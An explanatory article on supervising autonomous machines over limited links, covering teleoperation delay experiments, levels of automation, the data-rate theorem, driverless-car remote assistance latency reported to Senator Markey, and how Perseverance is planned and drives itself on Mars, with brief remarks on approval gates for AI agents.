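# Supervising Autonomous Systems over Limited Links: Mars Rovers, Driverless Cars, Military Systems and AI Agents

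## What it means to supervise a machine through a narrow channel

In supervisory control, a human sets a machine's goals and limits and steps in from time to time, while a computer handles the moment-to-moment work. For example, a planner on Earth picks the rock that a Mars rover should drive to, and the rover steers around the stones on the way. Engineers developed the idea in the 1960s for mechanical arms on the Moon and the sea floor, and later applied it to aircraft, power stations and factories. People also oversee military drones, driverless taxis and AI agents this way. AI agents are programs built on AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer, such as writing and testing software.

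In all of these jobs, the channel between human and machine is narrow. The machine's sensors and logs record far more than the human will ever read, instructions arrive late or seldom, and the machine often has to act before an answer can arrive. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how much it may do in the meantime.

### Between steering and full autonomy

A machine that has to stay on course needs a control loop, a repeated cycle of measuring where things are, comparing that with where they should be, and acting to reduce the difference. Whoever or whatever does the comparing and acting "closes" the loop. In teleoperation, a human closes it from a distance by watching a camera picture, moving a joystick, and seeing in the picture what the arm or vehicle did. In supervisory control, a computer closes the loop, and the human changes the goal.

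The operator controlled every movement of the first remote manipulators. *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, by the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, traces them to Argonne National Laboratory around 1945, where mechanical linkages carried an operator's hand movements into a sealed cell of radioactive material. Television later let the operator sit any distance away, but greater distance meant longer delays. By 1965 laboratory experiments had shown that delay made direct steering difficult, and the lunar lander Surveyor ran into the same problem on an actual mission.

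To deal with the communication delay in controlling manipulators on the Moon and beyond, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan (1967) proposed giving the remote machine a computer that could make small decisions itself, while keeping a supervisor on Earth. This arrangement turned out to help even without a delay, because a computer next to the gripper can react to a slipping object sooner than a distant person can.

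*A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (Simon McCandlish, 1967) describes a simulation built at MIT in which an operator and a computer divided the work of moving a block. A pair of fingers on a screen had to pick up the block and set it down in a hole. The operator could steer the fingers with two knobs or switch on one of three stored routines, which grasped and lifted the block, searched for the hole, or lowered the block and let go. While a routine ran, the computer ignored the knobs and worked from simulated touch, load and speed sensors. The operator regained control when the routine finished, or could switch it off sooner. McCandlish's ideal was for the human to become a supervisor instead of an operator, giving complex instructions to a machine that carries them out or, if it cannot, requests new ones.

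By 1984 supervisory control had a standard definition, with a strict and a loose sense, set out in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984). In the strict sense, the computer itself closes a loop through sensors and motors, so it can respond to something new with only general permission from the supervisor. In the loose sense, the computer only translates, turning a brief command into detailed movements or many readings into a tidy display. The two can look alike to the supervisor, who sees and acts through the computer either way. The strict sense is the one that matters when the channel is narrow, because only a computer that can respond to new information can cope while the human is out of reach.

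Sheridan and Hennessy also broke the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it and make small adjustments, intervene when necessary, and learn from the result to plan better. Monitoring and adjusting repeat quickly, while learning feeds back into planning only at long intervals. A supervisor who waits forty minutes for each reply can therefore still plan and learn, but small adjustments will arrive long after they were needed.

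*Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) puts direct control at one end of a range and supervisory control at the other. Full autonomy lies beyond supervisory control. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, by NASA's Charles Billings (1991), uses "autonomous operation" for systems that follow their designers' instructions and need no attention or management from the pilots. Under supervisory control, by contrast, the human must always be able to at least set new subgoals along the way.

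### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, divided the range from manual work to full autonomy into ten levels, and engineers still use their scale. At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer lists options, narrows them down or recommends one, and the human still chooses. At level 5 the computer carries out its chosen action if the human approves. At level 6 it announces the action and goes ahead unless the human stops it in time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts without waiting, then reports to the human every time (level 7), on request (level 8), or only when its own rules call for it (level 9). At level 10 the computer decides and acts without reference to the human.

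A single level of automation rarely describes a whole machine. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe drone control as a set of nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft flying, the next steers it between waypoints, and the outermost manages the mission and the payload. Each loop can have its own level of automation, but if an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail with it. Cummings and Mitchell argue that one person can handle several drones only if the innermost loop is fully automatic, since flying even one drone by hand takes most of a person's attention. The Airbus A320 airliner also combines different levels of automation. Its computers always enforce limits on bank angle, as Billings describes, but the aircraft will not begin a programmed descent from cruising height until a pilot enables it.

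### Consent, veto and the loop

Level 5 on the scale is a consent rule, under which the machine acts only after someone approves, while level 6 is a veto rule, under which it acts unless someone says no in time. Cummings and Mitchell match these levels to what aviation calls "management by consent" and "management by exception". The A320's descent works by consent. A flight management system that flies the whole programmed route unless the pilots change it works by veto. So does the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulator, which showed a box on the screen up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing and went ahead if the operator did not intervene.

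With a good link and an attentive human, the consent and veto rules can lead to the same actions. If a message goes missing or the human is busy, a machine under a consent rule waits, while one under a veto rule proceeds even though nobody has checked its decision. Consent is the safer choice where waiting does no harm, but a poor one where waiting is dangerous, as for a car stopped across a railway line. Billings favoured consent as a way of keeping pilots involved, provided it was informed, but he saw that it could easily become perfunctory.

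Military writers classify supervision by the human's position relative to the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the Pentagon's categories as of March 2026. With a human "in the loop", a weapon engages only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can select and engage targets itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon needs no further intervention once activated.

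Outside the military, people often use "in the loop" for any consent rule and "on the loop" for any veto rule. This only roughly matches military usage, in which a "fire and forget" missile counts as having a human in the loop because a person picked the target, even though that person has nothing more to do after launch. It therefore matters how much a single approval covers. The team behind a Mars rover approves a whole day's driving at once, while the user of an AI agent may approve one command and soon be asked to approve another.

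### Three ways a channel can be narrow

Latency is the time a message takes to travel from one end of a link to the other. Radio waves take about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions in their orbits. Engineering can't shorten these times. On Earth, latency is usually a fraction of a second. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collected figures from American driverless-vehicle companies in 2026. Among the companies that answered, average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds.

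Data rate is how much data the link can carry in a given time. In the extreme case, a jammed radio has a data rate of zero. Data rate is independent of latency. A hard disk sent by post delivers an enormous amount of data very late, while a weak radio can deliver a few words immediately. McCandlish named transmission delay and the difficulty and cost of sending the operator enough feedback as two of the most obvious obstacles to working on Mars or the ocean floor from a desk.

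Human attention can be the bottleneck even when the link is perfect. A supervisor cannot follow everything in a complex system, and Sheridan and Hennessy add that a person may be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with all the information available. They wanted the computer to help by showing only what a decision requires, alerting the supervisor when something fails, and suggesting courses of action or setting out their likely results. The drawback is that the supervisor then judges the situation from information the computer has selected.

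Engineers use "bandwidth" for the amount of information that can pass between machine and supervisor in a given time, whether the link or the person sets the limit. The machine depends on response time, the total time between sending a request and receiving a usable answer. Suppose a car sends a question over a link that takes 250 milliseconds each way, and the question waits five seconds for a free member of staff, who needs ten seconds to look at the scene and decide. The response time is 15.5 seconds, of which the link accounts for half a second. Halving the link's delay would save a quarter of a second, while adding another person to the shift might save five seconds.

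### Four cases

Military systems include uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles and the weapons they carry. Commanders supervise them over radio and satellite links that an enemy has reason to jam, so they must set many of the limits before contact is lost. A 2012 Department of Defense directive, for instance, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed not to pick new targets by themselves if the link fails.

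The link to a Mars rover is cooperative and very long. Controllers send a plan about once a day. The rover carries it out alone and sends back the results, which controllers use to make the next plan.

When a driverless car meets something its software cannot resolve, such as a confusing road closure, it requests help from remote staff, which the industry calls remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the car starts the exchange and that its driving system can reject the advice it gets. Tesla also allows teleoperation, in which staff take over and drive the car remotely, at up to 10 miles per hour, according to Senator Markey's office.

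AI agents work inside computers. A user gives an agent a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, runs commands, browses the web or sends messages until it has finished. At certain points, typically before a step that would be hard to undo, it must stop at an approval gate until a human or an automated reviewer permits the action.

| | Typical delay | What the human sends | Who starts the exchange | Machines per human | If nobody answers |
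|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military systems | About a quarter of a second one way through a high-orbit satellite; no contact at all under jamming | Missions, limits, target choices, orders to halt | Usually the human; the machine under some consent and veto rules | Often less than one, with several people to a large drone | The machine follows instructions loaded beforehand, such as flying home |
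| Mars rovers | 3 to 22 minutes one way, plus the wait for the next daily session | A plan for the day | The human, on a schedule | Far less than one, with a large team to each rover | The rover finishes its plan and waits in a safe state |
| Driverless cars | 0.1 to 0.3 seconds one way | Advice, answers, approvals | The car | About 43 at Waymo | The car typically pulls over and stops |
| AI agents | Well under a second on the network; seconds to hours for the person | A task, corrections, permission or refusal | The human at the start, then the agent at each approval gate | From one to dozens or more | The agent waits, or a preset rule or automated reviewer decides |

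The figure of 43 comes from dividing Waymo's fleet of 3,000 cars by the roughly 70 assistance staff it had on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026. It somewhat overstates how many cars each person supervises, because the fleet includes parked cars and staff respond to requests rather than watch particular vehicles. When Cummings and Mitchell wrote about drones, one aircraft still needed many operators, and they treated having one operator supervise several aircraft as a future goal.

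For AI agents, the link is fast but human attention is scarce, so a faster network would not make supervision easier. A request for approval reaches the user's screen almost at once, but the user may be in a meeting, asleep, or partway through dozens of other requests. To answer it properly, the user has to read a command and work out what it would do. An agent can write commands faster than anyone can read them, and the same user can start ten more agents in about a minute.

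## How delay and data rate limit what a human can control

People can operate a distant machine through a delay of several seconds, as long as nothing important moves while they wait. In traffic, a third of a second may be too long. Engineers have measured these limits since the 1960s. Control theorists have since shown that a link also needs a minimum data rate to keep an unstable machine under control.

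### Moving and waiting

Two years before he and Sheridan proposed supervisory control, William Ferrell measured how delay affects direct steering. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965), he put a delay between a hand control and the mechanical gripper that copied its movements. The gripper could move in two directions and close a pair of parallel fingers. In an early version of the experiment, run with Sheridan, people had to grasp a small block with a delay of 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. They could see the gripper clearly, but not the control in their own hand.

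Most operators settled on the same method without any instruction. They made a movement, stopped to see the result, made a correction, and repeated this until they had finished. Ferrell called this "move and wait". Each movement is open loop, meaning that the operator gets no feedback until the pause that follows.

The method works, but it is slow, and the time it takes is predictable. Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya (2020), in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation*, give a formula that condenses to:

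T = T₀ + N(r + d) + d

Here T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of movements, r is the operator's reaction time and d is the delay. Suppose a task takes 8 seconds without delay and needs five movements, and the operator reacts in 0.2 seconds. With a one-second delay, it takes 8 + 5 × 1.2 + 1 = 15 seconds. With a three-second delay, it takes 27 seconds. Every extra second of delay adds six seconds, one for each movement and one at the end.

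Completion time therefore rises linearly with delay, and more steeply for jobs that need more movements. Ferrell also found that the number of waits depended on the logarithm of the ratio between the distance to the target and the error allowed on arrival. Each halving of the allowed error adds roughly the same number of waits.

Ferrell's gripper was rudimentary. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) repeated the test with an arm that followed the operator's hand in three directions of movement and three of rotation. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and lowered a plate with a hole in it onto a peg. In half of the 360 trials, the operator saw on a screen what the camera had filmed 3.5 seconds earlier. With this delay, all three students adopted move and wait unprompted, and the tasks took about ten times as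 long.

The delay most impaired the last stage of each task, when the students lined up the object and let go. Without the delay, they made up for the television picture's lack of depth by moving the peg quickly back and forth around the hole until it looked right. They could no longer do this when they had to wait 3.5 seconds to see each movement. They also struggled to hold the control still while they waited, since breathing alone could shift it. A tighter hole in the plate slowed them significantly with the delay but made little difference without it.

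Blocks and pegs stay where they are while the operator waits, and the method depends on that.

### When the operator cannot wait

An operator who keeps steering through the delay can do worse than one who does nothing. If a vehicle weaves from side to side, completing one full swing every second, and the driver's picture lags by half a second, the vehicle is already at the far right when the driver sees it at the far left. Steering right to correct it pushes it further out and widens the next swing. Penin and Matsumoto (2002) state in *Teleoperation With Time Delay* that once the delay reaches half the period of a swing, a correction adds to the error instead of reducing it. Slow, gentle corrections avoid the problem, but a driver who makes only those can't react to anything sudden.

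Delay often starts to impair remote control at a few tenths of a second, though the threshold depends on the task. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people driving a mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, many people using a surgical robot had switched to moving, then waiting to see the result, at delays of 200 and 300 milliseconds. Farajiparvar and colleagues describe a task that tolerated longer delays, in which a surgeon placed heart stents by remote control. Delays of up to 250 milliseconds made no significant difference, and performance suffered only above 400 milliseconds.

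Some people can manage much longer delays if they are free to slow down. In the path-tracing tests in *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, they kept their accuracy at delays beyond 1.5 seconds by pausing between movements. When the experimenters set the pace, errors kept growing, and some people could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed. A remote driver has to keep pace with traffic, so often cannot pause like this.

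Distance accounts for only part of the delay. Penin and Matsumoto put the minimum round trip to low Earth orbit at 0.4 seconds, but the delay for robots there is usually 5 to 7 seconds because relay stations and computers add the rest. Software can also add delay on the ground. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team warned in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) that a signal filter may need less than a millisecond of computing time and still delay a robot's movements by more than 200 milliseconds. The team advised engineers to measure the delay across the whole loop, including the human, and to aim for less than about 100 milliseconds.

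For delays of a few seconds, engineers can give the operator a predictive display, which shows a simulated robot responding at once while the real one follows later. Penin and Matsumoto describe a problem with this approach, called the Roseborough dilemma. If the simulation is poor, the commands may fail or press the robot too hard against something, but if it were perfect, engineers could program the whole task in advance and nobody would need to steer. In practice, the display is a useful approximation, and the robot needs some ability to handle the errors itself. For delays of several minutes, Penin and Matsumoto describe supervisory control as the most widely accepted method.

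### The response-time rule

Delay is most harmful when the machine can do something irreversible before a correction arrives. A human can prevent the harm only if the response arrives before the act becomes irreversible. The response time includes any wait in a queue and the time the human spends thinking. If the machine doesn't ask for help, it also includes the time the human takes to notice the problem.

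Verma, Maimone and colleagues report in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* that the rover Perseverance averages about 92 metres an hour when it steers itself around hazards. It could cover about 61 metres during a 40-minute radio round trip, which is close to the longest between Earth and Mars. If a picture showed a drop ten metres ahead and a controller ordered a stop as soon as the picture arrived, the rover would reach the drop after six and a half minutes, more than half an hour before the order reached the rover. The rover therefore has to detect the drop itself, even though it moves slower than walking pace.

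A car travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour) covers 7.5 metres during a half-second round trip over the link. If the human also needs five seconds to understand the scene and decide, the car covers another 75 metres before the answer arrives, and braking takes further distance, so a link with no delay would shorten the total by only 7.5 metres.

An AI agent that runs a command every two seconds will run 300 commands in the ten minutes a user takes to reply. Many of these may be harmless, such as opening a file, and the user may be able to reverse others by restoring an earlier version. But the user can't recall an email that has reached its recipient or recover a deleted file that had no backup. There is almost no time to stop actions like these once they start, so the user has to decide whether to allow them before the agent acts.

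Designers can meet the rule by shortening the response time or, often more easily, by keeping the act reversible for longer. An email program can hold outgoing messages for a minute, a computer can keep deleted files in a folder for a month, and a car can slow to walking pace when its software's confidence is low.

The rule also applies to vetoes. Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulator gives the operator up to 30 seconds' warning, which protects against a mistake only if the operator can notice the message, assess the target and reply in that time. If the system must instead wait for the operator's consent, the operator faces such a deadline only when waiting is dangerous.

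### How many bits it takes to keep a machine stable

Even a link with no delay can carry too little information to control an unstable machine, in which a small error grows by itself. A broom balanced on a hand is unstable, and so are some aircraft without their flight computers.

In 2004 Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, published versions of what control theorists call the data-rate theorem. To stabilise a machine from outside, the link has to deliver information faster than the machine's own instability creates uncertainty. For a linear system, one in which doubling an error doubles its effects, the condition is:

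R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|

R is the data rate in bits per time step. Each λᵢ belongs to one mode, a pattern in which errors grow or shrink, and |λᵢ| is the factor by which an error in that mode multiplies in one step if nobody corrects it. The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix that maps the machine's state from one step to the next. The sum includes only the unstable modes, where |λᵢ| is greater than 1, because errors in the other modes die away without correction.

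A single mode that grows by a factor of 2 per step shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the controller knows the machine's position to within a range of one centimetre. A step later, the range has doubled to two centimetres. With one bit, the controller can learn which half of that range the machine is in, which brings the range back to one centimetre. The uncertainty grows without limit if the controller receives less than one bit per step, and can shrink if it receives more.

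Suppose a machine has three modes, whose errors multiply by 2, 1.5 and 0.5 at each step. The third is stable, so it adds nothing to the required data rate. The other two require log₂ 2 + log₂ 1.5 = 1 + 0.585, or about 1.6 bits per step. If the machine takes ten steps a second, no controller can keep the errors bounded unless the link carries more than about 16 bits per second.

Sixteen bits per second is very little for a radio link. Penin and Matsumoto describe a Japanese satellite robot with a link of 1.5 million bits per second, most of which carried two slow video streams. The theorem gives the minimum rate for perfectly coded information, but a human operator needs pictures. A human sending corrections, however, may well supply less than that minimum. Someone who picks one of four replies every ten seconds supplies two bits each time, or 0.2 bits per second, about an eightieth of what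 this machine needs.

Delay adds to the difficulty. Whatever the data rate, a disturbance in the mode that doubles ten times a second grows about a thousandfold during a one-second delay, before the first correction based on it can arrive.

Both problems become much smaller if an onboard computer stabilises the machine. If the computer senses and corrects the two growing errors so that each shrinks from step to step, the sum has no terms left, and the link doesn't need to carry any information to keep the machine stable. The human can use the few available bits to set goals instead. With an autopilot, for example, a drone pilot can send the coordinates of the next waypoint and then nothing for several minutes, rather than a constant stream of corrections.

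A stable system can still do the wrong thing, as when a car drives smoothly down the wrong street. The theorem gives the number of bits needed to keep errors bounded in a system that engineers can describe with equations, but there is no comparable formula for how much a user must tell an AI agent to keep its plan in line with what they want.

### What the car companies told the Senate

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about the latency between their vehicles and their remote staff. Five gave some figures, in their letters or in later correspondence with his office. Tesla and Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave none. Aurora (2026) replied that a lack of response from remote staff should not affect safety, since the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as leaving the freeway.

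| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms (median) | Not published |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms (median) | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not published | Not published |

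Markey's office cited 2019 research by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That fits the laboratory results for mobile robots. The companies' figures cover only one direction, so they look better against this threshold than they should. In Ferrell's and Black's experiments, the delay covered the whole loop, from the operator's movement to the sight of its effect. On that basis, Waymo's links take about 300 milliseconds from American centres and 500 from abroad, and Motional's takes 380, so nobody should steer a car over these links at normal traffic speeds.

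Almost none of the driverless car companies want humans to drive their cars remotely. In its letter to the senator, Waymo rejected remote driving because it is far more sensitive to latency than advice is. When a Waymo car sends a question, its own software keeps driving and taking in new information, and it usually resolves the question before anyone replies. If advice does arrive, the car first checks it against the current scene. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The exchange takes seconds on average, including the human's response time.

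The response-time rule supports Waymo's argument where collisions are concerned. Staff who need several seconds to respond could never prevent one, so Waymo leaves collision avoidance to the car. Their advice only has to arrive before a hesitating or stopped car becomes a hazard. Markey's office conceded that no research or federal standard has established how much latency would make remote assistance dangerous.

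Tesla's remote drivers, who step in only as a last resort, limit the effect of delay by driving slowly. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. At that speed the car travels about 2.2 metres during a half-second delay, compared with 7.5 metres at about 34 miles per hour. Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained employee prompts the car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

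The sharpest disagreement was over staff abroad. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, while the other six companies employ none overseas. Markey's office argued that greater distance increases the risk of lag and interruption. Waymo replied that the network route matters much more than distance, since its American centres have the same latency despite being over 1,000 miles apart. The office countered that, by Waymo's own figures, its overseas latency is two-thirds higher than its domestic latency.

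The office is right that there is a gap, and distance explains part of it. Light in an optical fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to travel the roughly 11,000 kilometres between the Philippines and California. But the gap matters little for advice. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels three metres during an extra 100 milliseconds of delay in each direction, compared with 75 metres while a person thinks for five seconds.

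The office's other objections are stronger. Waymo's overseas assistants hold Philippine driving licences, and the office doubts that these can substitute for passing an American test. Waymo says it trains the assistants on local road rules and that a US-based team handles collisions and other complex events.

A school bus incident also weakens Waymo's assurance that its cars can reject bad advice. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the assistant an outdated view, but offered no evidence that it had. A car can check whether a suggested path is clear. But if its software can't determine whether a bus is loading children and it asks a person, it may have no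 independent way to check the answer, however quickly the answer arrives.

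## How a Mars rover is commanded once a day

The rover Perseverance has explored the area around Jezero Crater on Mars since February 2021. Because of the radio delay, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California don't steer it directly. They usually send one plan for each Martian day, or sol, which is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day. They find out how a drive went only after it ends.

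### One planning cycle

A cycle begins when the results of the last drive reach Earth. The rover collects far more data than it can send. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, by Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, puts the images from a 200-metre drive at more than 250 megabytes. The rover first sends fault reports and pictures of the ground under its wheels and in the direction it will probably go next. The team usually requests only about a fifth of the images the rover used to navigate, and most of those come last.

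An analyst then decides whether the rover may drive again by checking whether a fault stopped the last drive early, whether all the wheels are on the ground, and whether the pictures show a hazard nearby. These checks are usually enough for a "Go" or "No-Go". The analyst reviews the middle of the drive after making that decision, because a problem there rarely matters if the rover ended up in good condition.

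Next, the team divides the sol between driving and science. The rover has to stop for many observations and for most radio sessions. Its motors are too cold to use early in the morning, and a low Sun spoils the pictures from its navigation cameras. During a month of almost continuous driving in 2022, these limits left at most four and a quarter hours a day for driving.

Engineers called rover planners then draw the route. They can choose the exact path for up to the first 30 metres, using a 3D model built from the rover's latest pictures. Beyond that, they rely on orbital images, setting waypoints up to about 120 metres apart and leaving the rover to find its way between them. They also mark areas the rover must stay inside or keep out of, limit how far it may tilt or slip, and set an end time for the drive. Planners of earlier rovers wrote and maintained the command sequences themselves,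 but Perseverance's planners draw the route by clicking on a 3D map, and software turns it into commands.

Planners test each draft in a simulator that runs the rover's own flight software, starting from the rover's last reported state. *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020 Robotic Operations* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues) reports an average of about 60 simulations per planning day, each taking around 20 seconds. Planners can therefore move a waypoint, see what the rover would do, and move it again until the team locks the plan. Other programs check the commands for errors. The team then transmits the plan through the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas.

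The rover carries out the plan with nobody watching. While it moves, its software checks for dozens of possible faults eight times a second. A fault stops the drive and blocks further driving commands until the plan or the team clears it. Many of these stops are routine. For instance, the rover normally drives itself until it reaches a time limit, which the software treats as a fault that the plan can clear.

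The team works five days a week, so Friday's plan usually covers three sols. Some activities still need a new plan partway through. For example, the rover can grind a patch of rock flat and then hold two instruments a few centimetres above it. The grinding may crack the rock or leave piles of debris, so the team always looks at the result before bringing the instruments close, as Verma and colleagues explain in their paper on the extended mission.

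Engineers cut the time needed to check whether a rock was suitable for grinding from hours to seconds by automating most of the checks. To save time, they also accepted a smaller margin for error in placing the drill when a mistake would only waste effort, but kept the original margin when a mistake could damage the rover.

### What the rover decides for itself

The rover steers between waypoints with software called AutoNav, which works out the shape of the terrain from photographs taken from two slightly different positions. Its ENav component then ranks about 1,700 possible paths, typically within 6 metres of the rover, by factors such as travel time and roughness. According to Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), ENav saves computing time by running its most demanding collision check on only a handful of the top-ranked paths.

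The software also allows for slipping. It works out everywhere the wheels could end up after about a metre of driving, then checks that none of these positions would let a wheel drop too far or bring the rover's belly too close to a rock.

Earlier rovers paused for about two minutes at each step to make such calculations, so self-driving could be up to ten times slower than following a path chosen on Earth. Perseverance has a second computer for processing images and can usually calculate while it moves. Its top speed is 4.2 centimetres per second whether it drives itself or follows a path chosen on Earth, because it is geared for climbing rather than speed.

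AutoNav judges only the shape of the ground, so a patch of deep sand may look safe to drive on. NASA explains that rover planners mark such hazards as keep-out zones on the rover's map. They also use these zones to protect interesting rocks and the sample tubes the rover has left on the ground.

AutoNav can also be too cautious. In March 2024 the rover entered ground so rough that the software repeatedly failed to find a path it rated as safe. For two months, planners chose the route themselves and sent the rover only as far as they could see. Those drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for the rover's AutoNav drives.

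The team responded by relaxing some of AutoNav's limits, which let the software choose from more routes. Engineers reduced the required clearance under the rover's belly from 25 to 20 centimetres, after confirming that it didn't need the extra 5. Over several months, they also raised the maximum tilt AutoNav could plan for, from 16 degrees to 24, and ran thousands of simulated drives before the last increase. They didn't change a separate limit that stops the rover at a tilt of 25 degrees, regardless of AutoNav's plan.

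Changing a limit can take several planning cycles, whereas a driver at the wheel might do it within minutes. In September 2022 the rover tried to cross a sand ripple it had crossed four months earlier. Planners had set the maximum slip at 60%, so the rover had to advance at least 40 centimetres for every metre its wheels rolled. It stopped when slip reached 65.5%. Three sols later, the planners allowed 90% for any single measurement, but a separate limit on average slip stopped the rover again. They then adjusted all the slip settings, and the rover got across on its third attempt, seven sols after the first.

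The rovers can also choose some of their scientific targets. The older rover Curiosity, which landed in 2012, carries an instrument called ChemCam that fires a laser at a rock to find out what it is made of. Since 2016 the rover has been able to aim the laser itself, using a program called AEGIS. Scientists decide beforehand which kinds of target they prefer. AEGIS then finds geological features in a camera image, ranks them by those preferences and points the instrument at the best (Francis and Estlin, 2018, *Automating Science on Mars*).

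JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* gives an example from July 2016. Scientists had asked for bright outcrops because the darker rocks nearby tended to be loose. After a 13-metre drive, the rover photographed its surroundings, picked a rock and fired its laser at nine points on it in less than half an hour. Without AEGIS, the scientists would have had to see the picture first and then put the target in their next plan.

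*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that, over 2.5 kilometres of new ground, AEGIS chose the kind of material scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24% without intelligent targeting. This is strong evidence that the program can apply a preference people have already expressed. It doesn't show whether AEGIS would detect something important that nobody had thought to ask for. But a poor choice uses only a little time and power, and even a less interesting rock yields a measurement.

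### Longer drives with fewer checks

On NASA's earlier Mars rovers, AutoNav covered less than 7% of the distance driven. Planners typically used it to add a few tens of metres to the end of a path they had chosen themselves. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Perseverance, AutoNav was free to steer around hazards for about 75% of the 42.3 kilometres driven by December 2025. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) gives a figure of more than 90%. The team's own figure of over 90% includes drives on which humans chose the path and the rover only mapped the ground along the way, so 75% is the fairer figure to compare with 7%.

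The rover first demonstrated AutoNav over long distances in early 2022. That March, the team began a campaign called Rapid Traverse to reach an ancient river delta. The rover covered 5,063 metres in 24 drives over 31 sols, more than in its first 13 months on Mars. AutoNav planned 94.8% of that distance.

The team made this possible partly by choosing ground that suited the software. A direct route of 2.4 kilometres would have crossed sand ripples and rocky outcrops, where planners expected many sols with less than 50 metres of progress. The team chose a 4.8-kilometre detour over easier ground, where planners expected 200 to 250 metres per sol. The team also cut back on scientific observations. The rover needed 24 drives, two more than planners had forecast.

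The campaign's longest run covered 699.9 metres over three sols. At the time, the results of each drive reached Earth too late for the next day's planning, so planners had to extend the route without knowing where the rover was. They sent the previous list of waypoints again, with new ones at the end. The rover had stored the number of its current leg, so it skipped the legs it had finished and continued from there. On the last day, the analyst could check only the drive from two sols earlier.

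Rankin and colleagues describe this run as "without human drive path input", which overstates the rover's independence, because people added waypoints on the second and third days. They did so without knowing where the rover would start.

On 19 June 2025 Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, the most any rover had covered in one sol. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) gives the duration as about 4 hours and 24 minutes. AutoNav steered for 403 of those metres. The operations team had scheduled the drive to start as soon as the motors were warm and worked out how late it could run before the Sun entered the cameras' view.

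In October 2026 the rover's total driving distance reached 45.22 kilometres, the longest of any vehicle on another world. collectSPACE quotes Mark Maimone, the robotics team's deputy chief, as saying that glare still forces the rover to park by mid-afternoon when it is driving towards the Sun.

### How position error ends a drive

Mars has no satellite navigation, so the rover estimates its movement by comparing features in successive pictures, a method called visual odometry. This shows whether its wheels have slipped, but each comparison introduces a small error, and the errors add up. On a long drive, the estimated position can be wrong by as much as 35 metres, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026).

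The position error hardly affects how the rover avoids a rock in front of it, because the cameras show where the rock is relative to the wheels. It matters for hazards that people have marked on an orbital map. If the rover is 20 metres from where its software places it, a keep-out zone is also 20 metres out of place. The software allows for this by enlarging keep-out zones and shrinking safe areas as uncertainty grows. For example, an uncertainty of 5 metres on each side of a 30-metre-wide safe corridor leaves 20 metres for driving, and an uncertainty of 15 metres on each side leaves none.

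This happened during the 2022 campaign, when planners wanted the rover to pass between two crater rims and had marked both as keep-out zones so that it couldn't drive into a crater. By the third sol of a weekend plan, the rover had driven about 470 metres since its last position check, and the enlarged zones blocked the way. It stopped after 14 metres that day. The planners had expected this, and stopping was right because the software could no longer guarantee that the rover would stay clear of the craters.

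Before the rover could move again, people had to work out where it was. The rover sent a panorama to Earth, and mapping experts matched it with pictures taken from orbit. The team then sent back the correct position with the next plan. Vandi Verma, the mission's chief engineer of robotics operations, described this message as "You're not lost, you're safe. Keep going." The process could take a day or more.

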